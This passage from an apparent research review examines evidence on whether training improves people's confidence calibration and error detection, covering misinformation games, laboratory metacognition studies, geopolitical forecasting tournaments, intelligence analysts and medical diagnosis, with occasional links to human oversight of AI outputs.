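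People also may not have changed their threshold. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that the bias index would rise in the same way if people kept the same threshold but all news began to look less true to them. Similarly, hit and false-alarm rates can't show whether a course for overseers made every output look a little worse or made people act on weaker suspicions.

The largest of the original studies, with 13,564 players, did show an improvement, as the area rose from 0.88 to 0.91. But that study had no control group and used only five items, two of them true, which players rated both before and after the game. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suggest that the true items were so obviously true that extra suspicion would not make people doubt them, while the false ones were more ambiguous. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

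One study of the game *Go Viral!* shows why evaluators need both a control group and equally difficult tests. A week after playing, people were better at telling true from false than they had been at first, but so were people who had played Tetris. The follow-up test used different items, which seem to have been easier. On a seven-point scale, the average rating rose from 4.97 to 5.18 for true items and fell from 2.60 to 2.20 for false ones.

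Two experiments by Maertens and colleagues show that repeated testing can prolong the effect of training. In the first, people took tests straight after playing *Bad News* and again 1, 5 and 13 weeks later, and they were still more suspicious at the end. In the second, people took only one later test, after nine weeks, and the added suspicion had disappeared. Both experiments used 18 false items and only three true ones, and the original main analysis left out the true ones. With three true items per person, a false-alarm rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

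Researchers who work on the games have since taken up the problem. In *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups*, Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024) included the ability to tell misinformation from real news among their explicit research questions. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that the games might affect how people judge real news and that the games' effects fade without further practice. They report that adding feedback exercises improved discernment.

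That reply is compatible with the reanalysis, since it concerns games with something added. It also makes sense that feedback would help, because it shows people what separates true items from false ones, while learning that manipulation is common mostly gives them a reason to doubt everything. *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, a review that cites work from 2026, says researchers still disagree about whether such games improve discernment or risk making people sceptical of all news. For the original games, general suspicion is the better-supported explanation of most of the effect.

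### Training people's confidence in the laboratory

Carpenter and colleagues tried to train self-knowledge directly. They analysed data from 61 people who completed ten online sessions: an initial test, eight training sessions of 270 trials each, and a final test. In training, people judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The software adjusted the brightness to keep everyone at about 75% correct.

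After every 27 trials, 29 of the participants received points for how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The other 32, the control group, earned points for the difficulty level they reached. The first group's points were a form of *performance feedback*, which shows people how their confidence compared with their accuracy over many items, whereas *outcome feedback* gives them the right answer after each item.

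The M-ratio rose in the trained group and not in the control group, while d′ stayed the same in both. Calibration, which Carpenter and colleagues measured with a version of the Brier score, also improved in the trained group. This improvement extended to images that people hadn't trained on and to a memory task of recognising words or shapes. The evidence that the M-ratio gain spread to memory was equivocal.

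Better calibration on the untrained memory task doesn't show that self-knowledge spread, even though the result looks strong, coming from an experiment with an active control group and fixed difficulty. Each trial earned 1 point minus the squared difference between confidence and accuracy (1 if right, 0 if wrong), which is the quantity the Brier score averages. The four confidence ratings counted as probabilities of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Someone who is right 75% of the time and picks among the four ratings at random, using each equally often, will average 0.61 points. The same person would average 0.81 by choosing "3" (⅔) every time, though their confidence would then carry no information about which answers are right. People could have carried that habit over to the memory task.

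The trained group's confidence jumped in the first training session. This might have been only a change of strategy, so Carpenter and colleagues simulated what raising everyone's confidence would do to the M-ratio. The simulated M-ratio fell, and they concluded that the observed rise in M-ratio must be real learning. They also noted that the M-ratio rose more gradually than confidence did.

### Why the gain in self-knowledge is in doubt

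Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, identified two other changes between the first session and the training. First, people earned points for their confidence ratings only in training, so they may have tried harder then. Second, the meaning of the ratings changed. In the first session, "1" meant "very low confidence", which on a two-way choice naturally means a guess, with a 50% chance of being right. In training, the scoring treated "1" as certainty of being wrong. People are seldom certain that they are wrong, so they had good reason to stop using the lower ratings.

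Either change could raise the M-ratio without any learning. Rouy and colleagues suggest, for example, that people may find it easier to apply two confidence ratings consistently than four. The simulation by Carpenter and colleagues doesn't settle this, because real data differ from it. *Examining the robustness of the relationship between metacognitive efficiency and metacognitive bias* (Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2021) describes a positive relationship between M-ratio estimates and average confidence.

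Rouy and colleagues reanalysed the original data and found that the trained group had already gained a significant advantage over the control group between the first session and the second. They found no significant further gain over the control group from the second session to the final test. If eight sessions of practice had produced the improvement, most of it should have come after the second session.

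They then repeated the experiment with points in every session and a scale on which "1" always meant 50%. The M-ratio didn't improve. The Bayes factor was 0.17, so the results were about six times as likely if training had no effect as under the alternative they tested.

In the repeat experiment, too, the largest jump in the M-ratio came later than the largest jump in confidence, even though the M-ratio hadn't improved overall. This weakens the argument from timing, because if the M-ratio only fluctuates at random, its largest jump will come about halfway through on average, while confidence jumps as soon as the points begin.

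The repeat experiment also has weaknesses. Its final analysis included only 18 of the 69 people who had completed the first session, and it compared them with the original study's control group instead of a new one. Rouy and colleagues had planned for up to 100 people but stopped at the first check, as their preregistered rule allowed. The 18 also seemed to begin with a somewhat higher M-ratio than the original trained group, perhaps because they were earning points from the start, so they may have had less room to improve.

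A much larger study had similar results. Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, ran two experiments with 518 people in total, about half of whom learned after every trial whether they had been right. Even after seven days of training, feedback did not affect how well people did the perceptual task or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, but it reduced response bias and improved calibration.

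In this study, people used feedback to adjust their thresholds and ratings but became no better at detecting their own errors, which is the pattern that the sceptical explanation of Carpenter and colleagues' results predicts. The study doesn't directly refute Carpenter and colleagues, because it tested outcome feedback and they used performance feedback.

The evidence therefore favours Rouy and colleagues' reading. Feedback can make people's confidence better calibrated, sometimes within a few trials, but nobody has clearly shown that it raises the M-ratio. Some results suggest that training can do more. For example, *Cognitive training increases sensitivity to internal uncertainty during decision-making* (2025) reports a gain after two groups of 34 people practised judging moving dots over three sessions, so some other kind of practice may raise the M-ratio even though awarding points for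 confidence didn't.

An experiment that could settle the dispute would randomly assign new participants to the two groups, give both the same confidence scale and pay from the first session, and test them again weeks later. It would also need far more than 18 people. Rouy and colleagues' simulations suggest that even 100 people would give conclusive evidence of a small gain only 74% of the time.

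## Calibration training in forecasting and intelligence analysis

Forecasters give probabilities for events that later happen or don't, so researchers can score those probabilities the same way as an overseer's confidence ratings. Some trials of forecaster training have been larger and longer than the laboratory studies of dots and brightness, and one involved professional intelligence analysts.

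### People who became well calibrated at work

Weather forecasters, who have put numbers on their uncertainty for decades, are the standard example of good calibration. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, describe experiments in four offices of the US National Weather Service, including one in which forecasters gave temperature ranges with a stated chance of being right. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, list racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as also well calibrated, and point out that all three groups get timely feedback on their judgements.

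Political experts do much worse. In Philip Tetlock's long-term study, experts were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 20 points on long-range forecasts in their own field (summarised in Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017, *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*). They had no training in using probabilities and no rewards for accuracy, and they rarely got prompt, clear feedback.

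Feedback is the usual explanation for the difference, and a plausible one, but the evidence for it comes mostly from comparing professions that also differ in other ways. A meteorologist forecasts rain every day from similar data and knows how often it rains in that place and season, whereas someone predicting whether a government will fall has few comparable cases.

Theory also suggests that feedback should help. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that people who learn each outcome before making their next judgement should always expect to be well calibrated. Without that feedback, they should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose an analyst thinks a ceasefire has a 70% chance of holding, and answers 20 questions that all depend on it. Saying "70%" each time may be reasonable, but either all 20 answers will be right or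 none will, and the analyst will look badly calibrated in both cases. Kadane and Lichtenstein concluded that training people to be calibrated may be misplaced. Their concern matters less when the questions cover many unrelated subjects, as they did in most of the training studies below.

### Eleven sessions of feedback

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 practice sessions. In each session, participants gave probabilities for 200 items and then received detailed performance feedback. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of participants already used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training.

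This sudden improvement suggests that people learned something simple, such as "my numbers are too high". The group that Carpenter and colleagues trained also changed its confidence in the first training session. Getting better at telling one's right answers from one's wrong ones would probably take longer and may require a different kind of teaching. In an experiment with slides of artworks, Stone and Opel (2000) found that calibration and discrimination respond to different training.

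A follow-up study, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), gives a better idea of what people had learned. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested 15 of the people they had trained, three months to a year after the training. For comparison, they also tested 12 untrained people and eight researchers, themselves included, who knew the literature on overconfidence. Everyone answered 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people, and gave the probability that each answer was right.

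| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | +6 points | −3 points | −7 points |
| Calibration term (lower is better) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| "Certain" answers that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Adjustment to difficulty (ideal is 1) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained people were still the best calibrated. They were nearly always right when they said they were certain, but they said so for only 10% of questions, compared with 22% for untrained people.

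The last row, however, shows that trained people were no better than untrained people at adjusting their confidence to the difficulty of the questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff split the questions into an easy half, on which people were right 81% of the time, and a hard half, on which they were right 58% of the time. They then divided the change in each person's average confidence by the change in that person's accuracy. With a ratio of 0.30, someone whose accuracy falls by 23 points lowers their confidence by only about 7.

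The training seems to have lowered people's confidence without making it follow difficulty more closely. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that untrained people's confidence would match their accuracy on a test where they got 78% right, and trained people's on a test where they got 63% right. The trained group scored 67% both in its last round of training and here, so it may have been well calibrated partly because the questions happened to be close to that level of difficulty.

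The study was small and its groups were not randomly assigned, but the results are still a useful warning. All eight were underconfident, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff think the eight had overcorrected because they were determined to avoid overconfidence.

### The Good Judgment Project

The largest test of forecasting training came from tournaments that the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Five university-based teams competed to predict world events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The Good Judgment Project did so well that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after two years.

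The project recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some of them to a training module that took an hour or less. It taught them to:

- start from how often similar events have happened
- average several estimates, including their own
- use statistical models where they could
- watch for common biases, including both overconfidence and excessive caution

The module also included a short test in which people rated their confidence and learned how accurate they had been. Later versions added lessons on politics. The control group forecast the same events without training.

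| Tournament | Trained forecasters | Controls | Improvement in Brier score over controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

The difference was statistically significant every year, even though the training took only an hour. The figures include only people who attempted more than 30 questions in the year, so they could be somewhat misleading if training affected who kept answering questions.

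In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, which covers the first two years, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues credit the training with correcting cognitive biases. But a Brier score can also improve without better calibration. In the first year, another 113 people took a different course, on imagining best and worst cases and questioning assumptions. Although their Brier scores were 11% better than the controls', Moore and colleagues say the course did not affect calibration or overconfidence.

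In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which lessons they had used. Forecasts based on comparisons with similar past events were more accurate than the others. This is only a correlation, and forecasters may have used comparisons mostly on questions where good ones were available.

### Less overconfidence for a whole year

Moore and colleagues analysed nearly 500,000 forecasts from the first three years. They treated the outcome a forecaster thought most likely as their answer, and the probability they gave it as their confidence. The project had also randomly assigned some people to online teams of about 15, whose members could discuss their forecasts but didn't have to agree.

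| | Average confidence | Answers that were right | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Moore and colleagues summarise these results as a fall in overconfidence from about 3% to 1% with teams and training together, although untrained people working alone began at 4.3%. About two thirds of training's effect came from lower confidence and one third from more correct answers. Among people in teams, trained and untrained forecasters didn't differ statistically significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

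The effect of training lasted the whole forecasting year, which was about nine months. All participants also received regular Brier scores, which may have helped sustain the effect.

Forecasters in their third year were no better calibrated than those in their first, which complicates the usual claim that feedback and experience make people well calibrated. Even the untrained people working alone were less overconfident than participants in earlier studies, whose overconfidence averaged 9 points. The volunteers were unusually well educated and motivated, and they had to give a probability for every possible outcome, which may discourage people from fixing on one. Because everyone received feedback, the project can't show how much it contributed to their calibration.

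The small gap between the forecasters' confidence and their accuracy is much better evidence of good calibration than their Brier scores. Moore and colleagues compare the forecasters to meteorologists partly because the two groups had similar Brier scores (0.14 in the last week before a question closed, against 0.13 for next-day rain), but Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare.

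A small average gap between confidence and accuracy can hide overconfidence at the top of the scale. About 8% of forecasts expressed complete certainty, and only 84% of those were right, compared with 90% of forecasts made with 95% confidence. Accuracy dipped in this way in both trained and untrained groups. An organisation that used a similar group's confidence to decide what to recheck would still need to include some judgements marked "certain".

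### What the training improved

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, used the project's data to study why training made forecasts more accurate. Their model separates bias, information and noise, which they illustrate with coin tosses. If a researcher tosses a fair coin twice, a forecaster who knows nothing more should give a 25% probability of two heads.

- *Information*: a forecaster who hears the result of the first toss says 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. The answers vary, but they vary with the outcome.
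- *Noise*: a forecaster who unwittingly hears about an unrelated toss also says 50% or 0%, but this variation has nothing to do with the outcome.
- *Bias*: a forecaster who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36% without hearing anything.

For real events, the model imagines that all the relevant evidence adds up to a number Z\*, and that the event happens if Z\* is above zero. The forecaster has an imperfect impression of it, Z. Both follow normal distributions, and Z\* has a variance of 1. Then:

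bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*

information = covariance of Z and Z\*

noise = variance of Z − information

stated probability = Φ(Z/√(1 − information))

The last formula assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If they knew, they would correct for both, and nobody could estimate either from the forecasts.

Satopää and colleagues coded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, so positive bias means expecting too much change. This bias is closer to response bias than to overconfidence, which counts as noise in the model. The estimates below are for forecasts made 30 days before the answer became known. The last column is calculated from the other two as information/√(information + noise).

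| | Bias | Information | Noise | Correlation of Z with Z\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Alone, trained | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Team, untrained | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

For people working alone, the fall in noise improved the Brier score by 6.2%, the fall in bias improved it by 0.8%, and information made no difference. Satopää and colleagues point out that the project's designers meant the training to reduce biases, and suspect that it helped people turn vague hunches such as "very likely" into consistent numbers.

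Part of the reduction in noise could come from lower confidence rather than better judgement. Someone who makes all their forecasts less extreme will have less variable forecasts, even if they can't tell likely events from unlikely ones any better. The correlation in the last column is a useful check, because it doesn't change when every impression moves the same fraction of the way towards its average. It rose from 0.30 to 0.33 for people working alone, which suggests a small gain in resolution.

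That gain is uncertain, though. If the untrained people had learned only to move each forecast about 9% of the way towards their average, on the model's scale, the model would give them a bias of 0.45, information of 0.32 and noise of 0.76. These figures match the estimates for trained people to within the published margins of error. The module's advice to start from base rates would have roughly this effect.

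The evidence of better resolution is stronger for teams. Training probably increased their information as well as reducing their noise (97% probability under the model), and the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.38. Perhaps trained people had more useful things to tell each other. This comparison used only 87 questions, compared with 191 for people working alone.

The trained teams still performed far worse than the best forecasters. Each year the project put the most accurate 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams. Their estimates give a correlation of 0.64. The project chose them for their earlier results, so their advantage shows the value of selection more than of training.

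### A commercial course for intelligence analysts

Kelly and Mandel tested whether a commercial course would help professionals. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took Calibrated Probability Assessments, a three-to-four-hour online course from Hubbard Decision Research. It has six video modules with repeated tests, followed by outcome feedback and performance feedback.

The course teaches two main techniques. In the *equivalent bet test*, people imagine choosing between two ways to win $1,000. They can bet that their answer is right, or spin a wheel whose chance of winning equals their stated confidence. They should raise their confidence if they prefer to bet on their answer and lower it if they prefer the wheel. In a *premortem*, they assume their answer is wrong and think of reasons why.

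The analysts took one test about a week before the course and another after it, usually within a few days. Each test had 20 true-or-false statements comparing the populations of two cities, and the analysts rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. For another 20 questions, they had to give a range with a 90% chance of containing a city's population. An earlier group of people had found the two sets of true-or-false statements equally difficult.

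The analysts began very overconfident on the range questions and improved greatly (d = 1.05). The published averages and test statistics imply that their 90% ranges contained the true figure a little under 40% of the time before the course and about 75% afterwards.

On the true-or-false statements, the analysts were underconfident from the start and became more so (d = 0.37). The statistics imply that their average confidence fell from roughly 70% to 62%. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, which could be due to chance. If the later statements were just harder, confidence should have fallen by about 4 points, but it fell by about twice that.

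Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident without improving their ability to monitor their own judgements. Analysts who had learned to judge their own reliability should have raised their confidence where it was too low, but these analysts lowered it. On the range questions alone, the course would have looked like a great success.

They also argue that better self-monitoring should have helped on both tasks, but people who gained more on one did not tend to gain more on the other (r = −0.06). This argument is weaker because, with only 70 people, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.29 to 0.18. Twenty questions also give a very rough measure of one person's calibration, which would hide much of any real relationship.

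The study had no control group, so some of the change may come from taking a similar test twice or from expecting the course to work. These effects are unlikely to explain the large improvement on range questions, especially since the course told people to start with extremely wide ranges. It is less clear that the course caused the smaller change on true-or-false statements, because an untrained group might also have become less confident after struggling with the first test.

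The result may also reflect this course more than calibration training in general. Kelly and Mandel note that the course spent much more time on overconfidence than on underconfidence, and that participants were told they would probably be overconfident at first. The equivalent bet test can move confidence in either direction, but a premortem mostly gives people reasons to lower it. A course that treated both mistakes equally might do better.

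Lowering these analysts' confidence could be harmful. Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts that were already underconfident, and they think real forecasts resemble the true-or-false task more than the range task. An analyst who says "60%" when "80%" is justified gives a decision-maker less useful information. Before buying such a course, an organisation should find out whether its own staff are overconfident or underconfident.

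### A training app

In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice tested much shorter training. They had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes with the more challenging version of the app's training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. The training was generic, so this is some evidence that it can carry over to a new subject.

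Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept. They compared people who were statistically matched on similar characteristics, but matching can miss unmeasured differences, such as how much someone cared about football. The lower overconfidence alone could also explain a better Brier score.

### Calibration, resolution and accuracy

These studies didn't all measure the same things.

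| Training | Calibration | Resolution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's feedback sessions | Better, but with limited carry-over | Confidence followed difficulty no more closely | Share of right answers about the same as untrained people's |
| Good Judgment Project module | Overconfidence roughly halved for people working alone | Possibly a small gain, more likely in teams | Brier scores 6% to 12% better, with slightly more right answers |
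| Commercial course for analysts | Much better for ranges, worse for true-or-false statements | Not measured | No gain on true-or-false statements |
| Training app | Modestly better | Not reported separately | Brier scores modestly better |

The gap in the third row would be fairly easy to fill. Kelly and Mandel compared each analyst's average confidence with their accuracy, but their published data include confidence ratings for 1,400 true-or-false answers before the course and 1,400 after it. Roughly 280 of the earlier answers and 340 of the later ones were wrong. That should be enough to estimate the type 2 area for the whole group and see whether the analysts' confidence distinguished wrong answers from correct ones any better after the course.

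## Calibration training in medicine

Doctors diagnose patients under conditions much like an overseer's. Most diagnoses are right, but a missed disease can be fatal. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) point out in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* that doctors also rarely get feedback on wrong diagnoses and tend to take the lack of feedback as a sign that they were right.

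In interviews for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*, radiologists described learning a case's outcome mainly when they had asked for more imaging or a biopsy. So they hear about their hits and false alarms, but they can't tell a missed cancer from a healthy breast until the cancer shows up later. A programmer reviewing AI-written code has a similar problem, because someone will soon point out that a rejected change was fine, but a merged bug may stay hidden for months.

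Diagnosis also differs from overseeing AI. Doctors usually work out a diagnosis themselves, choosing among many diseases, although some now check an AI's diagnosis. Most trials of diagnosis therefore report the share of correct answers rather than d′ or c. Diseases change slowly, while an AI system's typical errors may change with the next version.

Breast screening is closer to oversight. For each woman, a radiologist either recalls her for more tests or returns her to routine screening. If cancer counts as the flaw, recalling her is a rejection, and hits, misses and false alarms have their usual meanings. (Medical papers call the hit rate "sensitivity", which is not the same as d′.)

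### Confidence on hard cases

In an experiment that Staal and colleagues cite, 118 US internists diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They were right 55.3% of the time on the easier cases and 5.8% on the harder ones, but their confidence fell only from 7.2 out of 10 to 6.4. If a rating of 6.4 means a 64% chance of being right, they were overconfident by 58 percentage points on the harder cases. More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests, so those who most needed to recheck their diagnosis may have been less likely to do so.

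A set of hard cases can make doctors look worse than they are, though. Suppose 95 of 100 patients with certain symptoms have a common disease and five have a rare one. A doctor who diagnoses the common disease every time, with 95% confidence, is perfectly calibrated. If a researcher tests this doctor only on patients with the rare disease, the doctor will always be wrong and will look extremely overconfident. The internists' results show that confidence is a poor warning of error on cases that most physicians get wrong, but they don't show how overconfident physicians are in everyday practice.

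*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, an earlier experiment that shared some researchers with Staal's, asked internal medicine residents whether they wanted to consult other resources before settling on a diagnosis. They wanted to in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant. If a hospital gave a second opinion whenever a resident wanted help, 68% of the errors would get one. If it chose the same number of cases at random, 63% would.

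### Feedback after each diagnosis

Staal and colleagues tested whether feedback would help. They recruited 125 medical interns, of whom 116 finished, and had them diagnose 20 chest X-rays by choosing among four conditions and "no abnormality". One group got no feedback. A second group learned after each X-ray whether their diagnosis was right. The paper calls this "performance feedback", but it is a form of outcome feedback. A third group also saw the right diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognise it. Everyone then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

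| | No feedback | Right or wrong | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Average confidence, as a percentage | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Confidence minus accuracy, in points | +8 | −1 | −4 |
| R², all X-rays | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| R², easy X-rays | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| R², hard X-rays | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The gain in accuracy is large for 20 practice cases, and both feedback groups did significantly better than the group without feedback. Some of the gain may come from learning that only a fifth of the X-rays in the set were normal. The test came straight after the practice, so it didn't measure how long the gain lasts.

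The gain in calibration is much less certain. Staal and colleagues measured calibration with R², which here shows how well a straight line fits a plot of each intern's average confidence against their average accuracy. It therefore shows whether the more accurate interns were also more confident. Each intern could give all ten X-rays the same rating, which would not separate their right diagnoses from their wrong ones, and the group could still have an R² of 1 if the better interns gave higher ratings. R² also stays the same if everyone adds three points to every rating, so it doesn't measure overconfidence either.

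Even taken at face value, the rise in correlation from 0.05 to 0.19 could easily be due to chance in groups of 45 and 42 people (p is about 0.3 on a standard test for comparing correlations).

The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank mostly because accuracy rose. Interns who had feedback were 16 to 19 points more accurate than the others and only about 6 points more confident. Staal and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether the interns became better judges of themselves or just better at reading X-rays.

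The lack of improvement on hard X-rays doesn't show much either, because only two of the ten test cases were hard. An intern's accuracy on them could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

### Easy cases and difficult ones

Two other Dutch trials showed half of their participants the right diagnoses and got different results. *The Effect of Performance Standards and Medical Experience on Diagnostic Calibration Accuracy* (Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues, 2018) tested 42 specialists and 43 second-year students. Half of them saw the right answers to three cases, and then everyone diagnosed three new ones. *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) tested 69 trainee general practitioners on 12 more difficult cases, and half of them saw the right answer after every case.

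Both trials converted confidence to a three-point scale of 0, ½ and 1, scored each diagnosis on the same scale, and averaged the difference between the two, with 0 being a perfect score.

| | Average diagnostic score | Calibration error, no feedback | Calibration error, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nederhand and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.18 (p = 0.049) |
| Kuhn and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.46 (p = 0.20) |

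In the first trial, feedback improved calibration without changing diagnostic performance. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that, because the cases were easy, people who saw the answers may have learned that they were usually right and then given high confidence ratings without thinking about each case. If so, the improvement doesn't show that they got better at judging which of their diagnoses were right.

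The scoring rule makes this quite plausible. On Nederhand's six cases, someone who always gave the top rating would have had a calibration error of 0.21, lower than that of the group without feedback on the last three cases. On Kuhn's cases, someone who always gave the bottom rating would have had an error of about 0.42, as good as the residents without feedback and better than those with it.

Kuhn and colleagues also looked separately at right and wrong diagnoses, and these figures are more informative:

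| Average confidence, from 1 to 9 | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses | 6.49 | 5.90 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 5.30 | 5.11 |
| Difference | 1.19 | 0.79 |

Residents who saw their mistakes became less sure of their right diagnoses (p = 0.013 on the converted scale) and hardly less sure of their wrong ones. If anything, their confidence distinguished right from wrong diagnoses less well than before. The comparison was exploratory, and the paper doesn't test whether the effect differed between right and wrong diagnoses, so the result doesn't show that feedback damages self-knowledge, but it shows no sign of improvement either. Like Kelly and Mandel's intelligence analysts, the residents seem to have learned to be less confident in general.

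### Thinking again about a diagnosis

Doctors may need a better way to question their own diagnoses. Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, tested one method with 61 final-year medical students in Brazil. The students had 30 seconds to diagnose each of 12 pictures of skin conditions. One group then spent three and a half minutes listing the evidence for and against their diagnosis and two alternatives, while the other group did a word-search puzzle. Both groups then gave a final diagnosis and rated their confidence in it.

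The students who reflected were right 49.7% of the time, compared with 38.4% for the others. But they had started about 5 percentage points ahead, so reflection probably added closer to 6 points than 11. The researchers assigned whole clinical rotation groups instead of randomising individuals, which may explain the initial difference.

Reflection did not significantly change confidence or overconfidence. On the six hardest pictures, both groups were overconfident by more than a third of the scale. Reflection's lack of effect is surprising because writing down the evidence against an answer is a standard remedy for overconfidence. The premortem in the analysts' course works on the same principle.

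Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's adjustment ratio (the fall in confidence divided by the fall in accuracy, ideally 1) puts these studies on a common footing.

| | Accuracy, easy and hard | Confidence, easy and hard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US internists | 55% and 6% | 72% and 64% | 0.16 |
| Dutch interns, all groups | 65% and 40% | 63% and 54% | 0.37 |
| Brazilian students, no reflection | 60% and 17% | 66% and 52% | 0.32 |
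| Brazilian students, reflection | 77% and 23% | 69% and 59% | 0.18 |

The ratios are rough, because they treat a rating of 7 out of 10 as 70%. Costa Filho and colleagues also sorted the pictures by how well these same students did on them, which exaggerates the difference in accuracy. Still, in every group, confidence fell by well under half as much as it should have, and reflection did not help.

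### Practice on known cases

Training that aims at detection has better results, most clearly with beginners. In *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, undergraduates practised on hip X-rays. The results were essentially the same for percent correct and d′, so the students hadn't just become readier to report a fracture. *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* reports that the computer in this training marked the fracture after a wrong answer, and that training on more images helped people more with new ones. After several hundred trials, the best five students were right about 90% of the time, roughly as often as qualified radiologists, but the average student never reached that level. Fractures may be unusually easy to learn, since the students could already spot some before training.

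Calibration training for practising radiologists usually uses a test set of mammograms with known outcomes. Geller, Bogart and colleagues (2014), in *Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation*, ran a randomised trial that 102 radiologists completed. One group worked alone through at least 40 cases on a DVD and got feedback after each case on whether they were right and why. Another group discussed the same 40 cases with experts at a one-day seminar, and a control group did neither. Most participants took the final test three to nine months later.

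The DVD group became better at finding what three experts would have recalled. Their odds of a hit rose 1.34 times as much as the control group's (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.81), with no significant change in false alarms. If false alarms really stayed the same, d′ rose by about 0.18, a modest gain that points to better detection and not just a lower threshold. The seminar group raised more false alarms than the control group but did not get detectably more hits.

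The control group's hit rate also rose, by 7% on average compared with just over 10% for the DVD group, so a study without controls would have greatly overstated the benefit. The three experts who set the standard also wrote the teaching points, so the DVD may have partly taught people to agree with them. Hits did not clearly improve in any group when measured against actual cancers.

In Trieu, Lewis and colleagues' *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* (2021), training seems to have changed radiologists' threshold for reporting a tumour more than their ability to tell mammograms with tumours from those without. Twenty-five Vietnamese radiologists read 60 mammograms chosen to train them on a kind of tumour they often missed, saw their mistakes, and then read 60 others. Their hit rate rose by 11.4% of its earlier value, but the share of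 healthy women they correctly cleared fell by 18.5%, and the area under the ROC curve fell by 5.4%.

Trieu and colleagues conclude that training improved detection, and they have some evidence for this. A score that credits only marks in the right place rose by 11%, so the radiologists weren't just recalling more women at random. The second set was also harder, which could have lowered the ROC area even if the radiologists had improved. The study had no control group, so nobody can separate these explanations.

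Training can also aim to reduce false alarms. All breast screening readers in Britain must take regular test sets. Yan Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?*, studied an optional extra set about features that don't need a recall. Among the 317 readers who took it, correct decisions to return a woman to routine screening rose from 83.3% on the test before it to 88.0% on the test after, and the recall rate fell from 37.1% to 34.5%. The paper doesn't report the share of cancers caught. If a third of the cases in each test needed a recall, the other figures imply that the hit rate rose from about 78% to 80%, so detection would have improved. But the two tests contained different cases, and again there was no control group.

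### The prevalence that feedback teaches

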